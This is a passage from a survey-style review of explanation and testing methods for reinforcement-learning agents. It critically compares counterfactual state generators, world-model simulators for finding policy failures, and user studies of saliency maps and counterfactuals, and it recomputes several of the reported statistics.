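| Pong | 91.8 / 95.6 | 66.3 / 56.8 | 94.3 / 55.9 |
| Space Invaders | 100 / 53.1 | 29.6 / 23.9 | 46.0 / 19.8 |
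| Ms. Pac-Man | 100 / 90.2 | 37.0 / 73.6 | 41.6 / 55.7 |

SAFE-RL changed the fewest pixels in every environment. Its validity was clearly higher than GANterfactual-RL's in driving and Pong, but still below 50% in the other two games. The older method reached 100% in those two games, far above the 17% to 28% that Huber and colleagues measured. Samadi and colleagues trained it on different agents and found that it generated much the same scenes repeatedly in both games. A generator could achieve perfect validity by drawing one stock scene for each action, so validity means little unless the new state also resembles the original.

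SAFE-RL's high validity in driving may also arise because its training sends gradients through the agent, which lets the generator learn faint patterns that trigger the desired action. GANterfactual-RL learns from a discriminator that only imitates the agent, so such patterns are less likely to work.

The saliency map can also steer the generator away from a useful change. If an agent accelerates because the road ahead is empty, the useful counterfactual adds a car there. When the map gives the empty road a low score, the loss penalises adding the car but doesn't prevent it. SAFE-RL added a car directly ahead of one agent to make it choose the right-hand lane instead of staying in its own. Samadi and colleagues take such sensible changes as a sign of a rational policy, but a generator trained on ordinary traffic may favour sensible-looking scenes even when the policy isn't rational.

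Diffusion models, another kind of generator, produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. Researchers had used them to make counterfactuals for image classifiers by 2022, but Samadi and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was little research on using them with reinforcement-learning agents. Better images might not have the duplicate submarines, but they still wouldn't show whether play can lead to the pictured state.

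### Similar states can be far apart

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers can't simply reuse the definition of a counterfactual from classification, because an agent acts in sequences and has goals and plans. For example, Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent could change its plan while the board stayed the same, and no edit to the picture of the board would show that.

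The same researchers set out the practical objections in *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023). Two states may look alike even if getting from one to the other takes many actions or is impossible. If the environment is partly random, the agent may also fail to reach the state the explanation describes. Someone who follows the explanation as advice could waste a lot of effort.

An invented grid shows how visual closeness and reachability can disagree. The grid has five rows and five columns. The agent stands in row 3, column 2, and a dragon sits in row 3, column 5. The agent shoots whenever it has a clear line to the dragon along a row or column. A wall fills rows 1 to 4 of column 3, leaving a gap in row 5. Stepping on a lever in row 2, column 2, removes the whole wall, and nothing else can damage it. The agent moves one square at a time, but not diagonally. In each of these states, it would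 shoot:

| Changed state | Squares that differ | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of wall is missing in row 3 | 1 | Impossible |
| The agent is in row 5, column 5 | 2 | 5 |
| The whole wall is gone | 4 | 2 (onto the lever and back) |

Ranking the states by visual closeness gives exactly the reverse of the order by reachability.

Which ranking is better depends on what the person wants to know. Someone who wants the agent to shoot needs a reachable state. The impossible state most clearly explains why the agent doesn't shoot now, because it isolates the piece of wall that blocks the shot. But a trained network may respond erratically to a broken wall it has never encountered.

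### Searching over actions

RACCER never edits the state. Starting from the current state, it tries sequences of actions in the environment itself and builds a tree of the states they lead to. It keeps those in which the agent would take the desired action, then selects the one with the lowest loss:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

$R$ is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose that sequence, with a softmax converting Q-values into probabilities. $S$ is the probability that the sequence fails to produce the desired action, which RACCER estimates by simulating the sequence repeatedly. The paper lists all three weights as −1, but minimising the loss as described requires positive weights.

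Suppose each of the five moves through the gap has a probability of 0.9, while the two moves to the lever and back have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The wall also returns 30% of the time before the agent can shoot. If we divide the number of moves by 20 and set the weights to 1, the route through the gap scores 0.25 + 0.41 + 0 = 0.66, and the lever route scores 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2. RACCER selects the state with the lower score, which here takes more moves to reach but is one this agent is more likely to get to.

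The term $F$ keeps the explanation close to the agent's own behaviour, but it also changes the question. If the agent is certain to follow a sequence, that sequence is its future, so the reader learns when the agent will shoot but not what stops it from shooting now. Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge that their explanations concern the future and call them "prefactual".

They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on two small grid worlds. In the one with a dragon, 76% of GANterfactual-RL's states obeyed the rules of the game and 58% produced the desired action. Both figures were 100% for RACCER, as its design guarantees. RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% of cases, but in most of the others a well-trained agent would never take the desired action. GANterfactual-RL also got close to the worst possible score for reachability, partly because the scoring rule gave the worst score to any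 state missing from a limited search tree. GANterfactual-RL was also designed for images, not small grids.

The generator did worse with partly trained agents. When the dragon agent had a tenth of the usual training, the share of GANterfactual-RL's states that obeyed the rules fell from 76% to 47%. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that such an agent's actions are partly arbitrary, which makes it hard to learn what separates one group of frames from another. This is a drawback for debugging, which often involves agents that perform badly.

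### Recent work

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested both approaches on a larger problem. Their agent moves bicycles between five simulated hire stations and observes 38 numbers, such as bike counts and weather. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to numerical data and compared it with three versions of RACCER. The original version builds a tree, while Advance instead uses an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies and selects action sequences. Rewind uses the same algorithm to change the agent's past actions, showing what would have had to happen differently for the agent to decide differently now.

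| Method | Plausible states | Preparation | Seconds per explanation | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | About 16 hours | Under 0.001 | 0.69 |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | None | 191 | 0.31 |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | None | 35 | 0.57 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | None | 71 | 0.59 |

In this test, a state was plausible if it satisfied three rules, including that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. At these speeds, GANterfactual-RL takes less total computing time than Advance only after about 1,650 explanations. The RACCER versions need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add this ability to theirs.

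All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, but the task was easy because any different action counted. An action specified two stations and a number of bikes, so moving seven bikes instead of six would have been enough. A person who asks why the agent sent bikes to one station and not another needs a more specific counterfactual.

Other methods change the agent's actions instead of the starting state. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of play with an altered one, usually by reward. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this to actions such as steering angles, and seeks better results with the smallest possible change to them. These comparisons can show that another action would have been better, but not what in the observation led the agent to its choice.

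*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses learned simulators to work back from an action to a state. A person names the action they expected. A world model predicts the state this action would have led to, and a second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, predicts the state before that one. The person then compares this generated state with the real one.

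Singh and colleagues experimented with an agent that gathered ingredients for coffee in a small game world. They deliberately trained it in a fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The reverse model could therefore reveal the change by generating the layout it had learned. In a more varied world, the method might explain less. The real state is also a possible predecessor, because the expected action would lead from it to the predicted next state. An accurate reverse model could therefore return the real state unchanged, even though the agent would not choose the expected action there. A counterfactual is useful only if the agent chooses the expected action in it, which can be checked by running the policy on each generated state.

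## Can learned simulators find a policy's failures over time?

A generated frame can show a car close to a pedestrian, but not whether the car then brakes. To find out, a researcher has to let the policy act and watch what happens. Ordinary simulators allow this, but someone has to build every object and its physics by hand. A world model is a simulator learned from recordings, and it can start from an edited photograph, so researchers can use it to test a policy over whole episodes instead of single frames.

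In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) run a robot's policy inside a learned world model. The policy receives an image and an instruction and outputs a short series of movements. The world model takes the image and the movements and generates a video clip of the result. The last frame becomes the policy's next observation, and this repeats until the episode ends. The researchers use this loop to train policies, but it can also test a fixed policy if a person or a program judges how each episode ends.

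This judgement doesn't depend on the agent's own value estimates, so the test could expose a danger the agent rates as harmless, provided the world model can generate it. But errors accumulate, because each clip starts where the previous one ended. If each clip independently has a 95% chance of preserving what matters, the chance that ten clips in a row all preserve it is about 60%.

### Likely failures and extreme ones

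A search can look for the events most certain to cause a failure or for the failures most likely to happen in use. Suppose one series of sensor errors makes a car crash in 90% of simulations but occurs once in a million trips, while another makes it crash in only 10% of simulations but occurs once in a thousand trips. The first kind of search would favor the first series, even though the second would cause about 110 times as many crashes in use. An extreme failure may reveal an unsuspected weakness, but it doesn't show how often the car would crash.

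Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to generate likely failures. Their car enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second car, the intruder, arrives from one of the four roads. At each of 23 time steps, a sensor reports the intruder's relative position and velocity, which are four numbers with random errors. The simulator itself is hand-built. The researchers' model learns to generate the 92 sensor errors, $\epsilon$, that lead to a collision. If $s_0$ is the starting situation and $\rho$ is the smallest distance between the cars during the simulation, the target distribution is

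$$p(\epsilon \mid \rho = 0, s_0) \propto p\bigl(\rho(s_0,\epsilon) = 0\bigr)\,p(\epsilon)$$

The first factor is the probability that these errors cause a collision, which can lie between 0 and 1 because the intruder behaves partly at random. The second is how likely this sensor is to make these errors. A search for extreme failures would use only the first factor.

### Training a generator on near misses

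Wang and colleagues' generator is a diffusion model, which needs training examples. They had no collection of collisions, so they began with near misses.

The researchers first draw 256 error series from the sensor's normal noise, simulate each one and record the smallest distance between the cars. They train the diffusion model on this batch, with the starting situation and the distance as extra inputs, and set a cutoff so that the closest 10% of the simulations fall below it. In the next round, they have the model generate series for distances between 0 and the cutoff, simulate them, calculate a new cutoff and train on all stored series whose distances fall below it. For example, if the first cutoff is 0.10 and the closest 10% of the next batch come within 0.04, the third round uses distances between 0 and 0.04. Training stops when the cutoff reaches 0 or settles.

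As printed, the algorithm uses the sensor's noise distribution only to draw the first batch. The model itself generates later batches, so its bias toward likely errors could drift from round to round. To check the result against a sample of true failures, Wang and colleagues ran random (Monte Carlo) simulations until they had more than 1,000 collisions for each of the intruder's four roads. This took three weeks on a computer cluster.

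They also compared the model with the cross-entropy method, which moves towards dangerous samples in a similar way but describes them with a single Gaussian. If a car crashes when the intruder appears too far to the left or too far to the right, a single Gaussian has to either concentrate on one side or spread across the harmless middle.

The table gives the results. Density measures how well the generated failures concentrate where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated one nearby.

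| Intruder's road | Random simulations per collision | Method | Generated series that cause a collision | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 688,000 | Diffusion | 21.34% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| North | 1,320 | Diffusion | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 1.30% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| West | 46,200 | Diffusion | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 0.69% | 0.77 | 0.24 |
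| East | 10,800 | Diffusion | 1.60% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 1.38% | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model helped most in the south scenario, where it needed about five attempts per collision. Random sampling needed 688,000, and the cross-entropy method found no collisions. In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method produced collisions almost three times as often as the diffusion model and took about 32 hours of computing, compared with the diffusion model's 90, but it covered barely half as many of the true failures. Wang and colleagues explain that a generator that tries many kinds of failure also misses more often. In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method would therefore be better for finding one crash quickly, and the diffusion model for learning how many kinds of crash there are.

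More than half of the true failures in the west had no generated counterpart, so Wang and colleagues overstate coverage there when they conclude that it was high in every scenario.

Which failures count as likely also depends on the sensor. The researchers set its noise variance to 1/0.15 so that collisions would be frequent enough to study. That is a standard deviation of about 2.6, and the simulator's lanes are 0.04 units wide, so a typical position error is about 65 lane widths unless the noise uses a different scale. The car follows a fixed driving formula, not a neural network, but the method uses only the simulated outcomes, so it could test a network in the same way.

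### Testing robots in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-built simulator with a learned one. The new simulator is Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, trained further on robot recordings. It takes the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions, and predicts what the robot's four cameras will show.

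The team tested eight versions of a policy that controls two robot arms. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. People watched eight-second generated episodes and marked each as a success or a failure. The team then ran the same combinations on real robots. Including later experiments, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

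The generated episodes ranked the policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. They are therefore useful for choosing between policies but not for estimating how often a policy will succeed. To measure ranking errors, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the prediction reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j]$$

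Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, but the world model predicts 50%, 20% and 30%. The model reverses the order of the last two, whose real rates differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.067.

In the next experiment, the team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials supported this order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The correlation comes from very few points. If it covers only the four changes, one at least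 this strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. They kept only those in which neither the image nor the request alone determined the safe action. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot in the generated video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

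These examples are convincing because the predictions could have proved wrong in the real tests. But the team doesn't report how many predicted dangers didn't occur in real tests, so the examples don't show how reliable the warnings are. The scenes were also chosen to be hazardous, so they are closer to extreme failures than to likely ones. The team acknowledges that the world model has difficulty with contact between objects, especially small ones. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper handled another.

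### The right success rate with the wrong failures

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about why the policy fails. Suppose a policy fails in 40% of real trials, 10% because it chooses the wrong object and 30% because it drops the right one. If the world model reverses these two figures, the predicted success rate is still correct, but a researcher who relied on it would try to fix how the policy chooses objects when most of the failures come from dropping them.

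In *WorldFailBench* (October 2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested seven world models, not including Veo, for such errors. They ran each of five policies for 50 episodes on each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. They repeated the episodes in each world model, and experts labelled every failure by type and by the stage at which it occurred. A planning failure means that the robot pursued the wrong target or followed the wrong order of steps, while an execution failure means that it attempted the right step but failed.

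The table shows how well differences between policies in RoboTwin matched those in the world models. The second column comes from running RoboTwin twice and shows how much agreement is possible given chance variation. The DW05 model has the best correlation for success.

| What the correlation compares | RoboTwin run twice | DW05 | All seven world models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
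| Planning failures | 0.80 | 0.46 | −0.12 to 0.46 |
| Execution failures | 0.83 | 0.35 | −0.31 to 0.35 |
| Stage of failure | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

DW05 partly predicted which policies succeed more often, but barely predicted the stage at which each one fails. The other six models had success correlations below 0.3, so DW05 is the main evidence that agreement on success need not extend to failures. Each correlation also covers only five policies, three of which are the same policy trained on different amounts of data.

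The failure frequencies were wrong too. The average error for each type was between 16 and 34 percentage points, compared with 6 between two runs of RoboTwin. In a task where the robot has to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the RoboTwin episodes and failed while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A researcher using DreamDojo would have tried to improve how the robot places blocks, even though its main problem was grasping the small block.

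Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the world models could predict the effect of a small change to a scene. They found 60 pairs of similar RoboTwin scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the difference again with new runs. The best model for each kind of change identified the easier scene in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Repeated RoboTwin runs identified it in at least 95% of pairs. Turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

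The models underestimated the size of the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons, partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. A fall from 100% to 0%, as in all four RoboTwin examples they describe, is the largest possible, so a model can't overestimate it. The choice of pairs doesn't explain why the models so often got the direction wrong.

Results in LIBERO, another simulator, were worse. No model identified the easier scene in more than 17.5% of pairs for any kind of change. Some models predicted complete failure in both scenes, which counts as an error because it is a tie. On a real humanoid robot, the lowest average error in the predicted frequency of each failure type was 9 percentage points. Some of this error may be chance variation, since there were no repeated real runs for comparison.

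### Ordinary scenes that break world models

Prediction errors can also come from ordinary scenes. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (August 2026) searched for ordinary starting positions that cause a world model to make large errors. They ran the same actions in the environment and in the world model, then compared the results. In their main task, PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. The agent, block and goal had 12,016 permitted arrangements.

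BasinLens uses a statistical model to guess which untested arrangements will have large errors. It also varies the worst arrangements found so far, one coordinate at a time. With 64 tests per run, it found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search and 40.6% for a standard search algorithm. The difference from the standard algorithm could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

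In a second set of arrangements, Shi and colleagues checked the neighbours of the worst cases with new random seeds. The average error score was 1.25, compared with 0.55 around randomly chosen arrangements, so the model predicted poorly across whole regions, not only in isolated cases. On world models of Atari games, however, simpler methods did best, either random search or the standard algorithm.

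Two cases show how a model's error can look like a policy's mistake. In a navigation task with two rooms, changing only the agent's starting position raised the average error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. The predicted agent stopped moving while the real one continued. In 92 of 900 arrangements of another task, the real agent passed through an opening in a wall, but the predicted agent stayed on the original side. Someone who saw only the prediction could conclude that the policy can't find the opening.

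The 900 arrangements were specially selected, so the figure doesn't show how common the error is. Large prediction errors also didn't reliably show where the world model harmed planning most. When Shi and colleagues had a planner choose actions using the true simulator instead of the model's predictions, its progress score was 0.44 higher in scenes with large prediction errors, 0.47 higher in scenes with medium errors and 0.33 higher in random scenes.

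### False alarms and hidden failures

Errors in the world model can create false failures, which the policy wouldn't have in reality, or hide real ones. Suppose a policy actually fails in 50 of 1,000 scenes, and the world model reproduces 40 of these failures but also shows 95 false ones. Only 40 of the 135 reported failures, about 30%, are then real. Searching for failures makes this worse, as it does with single generated frames, because the search favours errors that create false failures.

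Running the policy in the real environment on all 135 scenes would remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the 10 real failures among the 865 apparent successes. To look for those, a researcher has to test some apparent successes too, and a random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about 29% of the time. In the Veo experiments, predicted success was lower than real success, so false alarms must have outnumbered hidden failures overall, though hidden failures weren't necessarily rare.

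There are two ways to replay a failure that a world model predicts. One is to repeat the recorded actions from the same starting point, as Shi and colleagues did. If the result differs from the prediction, the world model was wrong. The other is to restart the policy and let it respond to real observations, as in the tests with the laptop and the red block. This shows whether the policy itself fails, though it may fail in a different way than predicted. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the world model correctly predicted that a robot collecting laundry would fail, but it showed the robot trying to grasp the basket, whereas the real robot dropped the cloth.

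A single replay may not be enough if the policy or the environment is partly random. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Dangerous scenes may be impossible to test repeatedly in the real world, and props only approximate the danger.

### From a failure to its cause

A confirmed failure shows what the policy does in a situation, but not which computation in the network causes it. Zhang and colleagues give the same caveat about their labels, which describe visible behaviour. For example, "planning failure" means that the robot went for the wrong object, whether or not the network contains anything like a plan.

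In one generated episode, the Veo team told the robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, and it reached for a banana instead. The team found that many failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern. The network may not connect the word "brush" with the object, or it may recognise the brush but have a stronger tendency to reach for bananas. Replacing the banana with another unfamiliar object would help distinguish these explanations. If the robot then picked the brush reliably, it could probably recognise the brush.

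A researcher can test the laptop case in a similar way by removing the scissors. If the robot's movements stay the same, the scissors had no effect on its actions. The network might not have detected them, or it might have detected them without using that information. More episodes with the same movements cannot distinguish these possibilities. The researcher would have to look for information about the scissors inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did for the Sokoban agent's plans, and then change that information to see whether the robot still closes the laptop.

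## Do these explanations help people judge an agent?

People deciding whether to use an agent may have only videos and explanations to judge it by. Studies from 2018 to 2023 tested whether saliency maps and counterfactual states help, mostly by showing simple games to students or online workers. Researchers asked participants to find an agent with a planted flaw, describe an agent's strategy, predict its next move, solve its task themselves, or rate how well they understood it. An explanation can do well on several of these tests without describing the agent accurately.

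### Finding the flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to rely on hint pixels. The students watched a video of each agent and judged which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

Olson and colleagues tested 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. The study's two Space Invaders agents had nearly equal average scores, but one couldn't see its own ship. Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations per agent. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states, and the other half saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. Participants noted which objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a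 chart of their own notes and said again which agent was malfunctioning.

| Explanation | People | Right agent, before → after | Wrong agent, before → after | Can't tell, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency videos (Greydanus) | 31 | 35.5% → 58.1% | 48.4% → 25.8% | 16.1% → 16.1% |
| Generated states (Olson) | 30 | 57% → 90% | 33% → 7% | 10% → 3% |
| Nearest recorded frames (Olson) | 30 | 63% → 47% | 30% → 30% | 7% → 23% |

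With saliency videos, the number of students who chose the right agent rose from 11 to 18. The totals don't show how many changed their minds in each direction. The rise is unlikely to be chance if seven switched to the right agent and none switched away (p = 0.02), but chance could easily explain it if 18 switched to it and 11 switched away (p = 0.27). No group watched the plain videos twice, so the second viewing may also have helped. But the students generally wrote that they had switched because the other agent attended to "the green dots", which makes the maps the likely cause.

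The result for generated states is stronger. Even in the least favourable case that fits the totals, 13 people switched to the right answer and three switched away from it (p = 0.02). Nobody had identified the specific flaw from the videos, but 60% did after seeing the generated states.

Correct answers fell from 19 to 14 with the recorded frames by Olson and colleagues' own counts, although they also write that the frames significantly improved people's answers. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.14). In one of the recorded frames, the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

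For the flawed agent, Olson and colleagues doubled the weight of the loss that removes action information from the encoding, so that the changes in the generated states would be easy to see. A real user might not be able to give the generated states this advantage, because someone testing unknown agents wouldn't know which one needed the adjustment.

Most of the generated frames also misrepresented what the agents would do. In the tests by Huber and colleagues described earlier, these two agents took the intended action in only 17% to 18% of the generated frames, though that may be an underestimate. People still did better with these frames than with the recorded ones, in which the agent really had taken the other action.

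People could identify the flaw without knowing what the agent would do in each picture. The flawed agent's ship never moved in its generated states, so people only had to notice which object stayed still. That clue can reveal an object the agent can't see, but it wouldn't reveal that an agent sees everything and pursues the wrong goal.

### Describing an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues tested this harder case in 2023 with three Pac-Man agents, one trained to value blue ghosts, one power pills and one survival. They recruited 90 online workers and kept 81. For each agent, people saw five important moments from its games and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned one point per agent for naming the right object, alone or with Pac-Man, so the maximum was 3. Someone choosing at random among the 21 possible answers would score 0.29 on average.

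The 30 people who saw only the original frames averaged 0.80 out of 3 points. The 28 who saw counterfactual states from Olson's method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw states from GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.001 and p = 0.038). The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents better, but still earned only 55% of the available points.

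The exclusions may have exaggerated the difference. Huber and colleagues removed seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody in the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could only apply to people who were given them. The remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may therefore have been more careful on average.

Huber and colleagues also conclude that Olson's method helped, but this is less certain. They had expected it to mislead people, so they tested only whether scores were lower than in the group without counterfactuals (one-sided p = 0.953). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

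Better understanding didn't help people choose between the agents. For each pair, they decided which agent should play for a high score and which should play to survive, and no group did significantly better than another. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

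In an earlier experiment, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) added relevance-propagation saliency maps to selected moments of play. According to the 2023 paper, people did no better on either task with the maps than with the selected moments alone. Participants earned 37% of the maximum score for understanding. That is lower than with GANterfactual-RL, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different participants and explanations.

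*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites the 2021 result as a reason to replace saliency maps with reward decomposition. This method trains an agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each type of reward. Suppose the estimates for one action are +100 for damaging enemies and −30 for damaging friends, and those for another are +60 and −5. The agent chooses the first action because its total is 70 and the other's is 55, and bars for the separate estimates show the trade-off. Huber and colleagues report that people earned 60% of the maximum score with this method, but the agent must be designed to use it.

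In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared reward bars with saliency maps. Their 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each participant saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Participants then described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts.

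People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the benefit of reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), but the benefit of saliency maps was not (p = 0.086). Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. Of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps, so Anderson and colleagues credit the maps with helping people notice this. But about half of all participants had seen maps, so 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

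### Predicting the next move

Predicting an agent's actions is a more objective test than describing its strategy. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people clips of a Pac-Man agent that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and half saw three object saliency maps. The saliency group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

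The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from saliency maps. If the reported spreads of 12.8 and 10.4 points are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points worse to 9 points better with maps. The saliency group also lacked information that the screenshots provided, such as where the maze walls were and what each object was.

The saliency group predicted the agent's behavior better in some clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. Iyer and colleagues think the map revealed what influenced the agent in this clip. But they compared the groups on ten clips, and this difference (p = 0.025) would not be significant after a standard correction for ten tests.

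Anderson and colleagues also asked people to predict each decision before seeing its explanation. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice in any group. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. On three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

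People may therefore describe an agent better after seeing an explanation and still fail to predict what it will do. Prediction was hard partly because participants had to infer a general rule from explanations of earlier decisions and then apply it to a new situation. Olson and colleagues cite these results as a reason to ask people to find a flawed agent instead.

Gajcin and Dusparic found a clearer difference when they compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL. One group learned about agents from RACCER's counterfactuals and another from GANterfactual-RL's, and both then predicted the agents' behaviour. The RACCER group did better than the GANterfactual-RL group, whose accuracy was 70.94%. There was no third group that saw no counterfactuals, so we can't tell how much either method helped.

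### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps of a chess program's move helped people find that move. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle appeared without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 |
| Greydanus | 40.84% | 70.95 |
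| Iyer | 24.60% | 102.26 |

Puri and colleagues write that Iyer's maps were "marginally better" than no map, but in their table, players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. They also claim in their summary that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced time by 31% over existing methods, but no direct comparison in the table gives either figure. They report no significance test. If each condition had a quarter of the 600 attempts, SARFA's gain of 15.7 points over no map is about 2.9 standard errors. That probably overstates the evidence, because the attempts came from only 40 players and 15 puzzles.

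Even if the gain is real, it shows that SARFA's maps were good hints but doesn't show that they matched what the program computed. A chess teacher who had never used the program could help players just as much by highlighting the key pieces. A faithful map could also make players worse. In Puri's main example, the white queen affects the Q-value of the chosen move, so Iyer's method correctly highlights it, but a player looking for the tactic may waste time on it.

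The same problem affects the experts' marks on 100 puzzles, because the marks would be the same for any program that finds the correct moves. A program could memorise all 100 positions and play the stored answer only when every piece matches. Removing any piece would stop it from finding the move, so a faithful map would highlight all the pieces equally. That map would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. A map copied from the experts would have an AUC of 1, even though it would be wrong about the program.

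The version of Stockfish used in these experiments searches through possible moves and rates positions with a heuristic, and is not a trained reinforcement-learning agent either. Puri and colleagues made similar maps for Leela Zero, which does learn by reinforcement, but the players' results concern Stockfish.

### Realism and satisfaction

Olson and colleagues also asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated counterfactual states 4.00, and images from a simplified generator 1.93. The researchers call this quality "fidelity", but the ratings measure only whether an image looks like the game. A perfect copy of a real frame would score well even if the agent would not take the intended action in it.

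The difference between the generated and real frames was not significant (p = 0.458). This doesn't establish that the two looked equally real, and the p-value is surprisingly high for a gap of almost a full point.

In the 2019 version of the study, participants also rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The rating rose for 15 people, fell for eight and stayed the same for seven (p = 0.098). Only half of the participants therefore reported an improvement, although Olson and colleagues suggest that the states improved most users' understanding, and nobody checked whether those who reported one were right. A lower rating could also be a good sign, if the participant had realised that the agent was more complicated than it had seemed.

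In the later study, everyone reported that the explanations were useful, including the group with recorded frames, whose answers became less accurate. With the Pac-Man agents, by contrast, people without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from people who saw Olson's states. Huber and colleagues had expected GANterfactual-RL to satisfy people more than no counterfactuals, but their one-sided test gave p = 0.996. A test in the other direction would give about 0.004, so the GANterfactual-RL group, who understood the agents best, were probably less satisfied than people without counterfactuals. Some complained about visible errors in the images, and the extra work of interpreting them may also have mattered.

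### How to expose a persuasive but false explanation

An explanation is persuasive if people believe it, and it improves understanding if it leads them to true beliefs about the agent. The tests above can fail to distinguish persuasion from understanding in different ways.

| Task | How a false explanation could succeed | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
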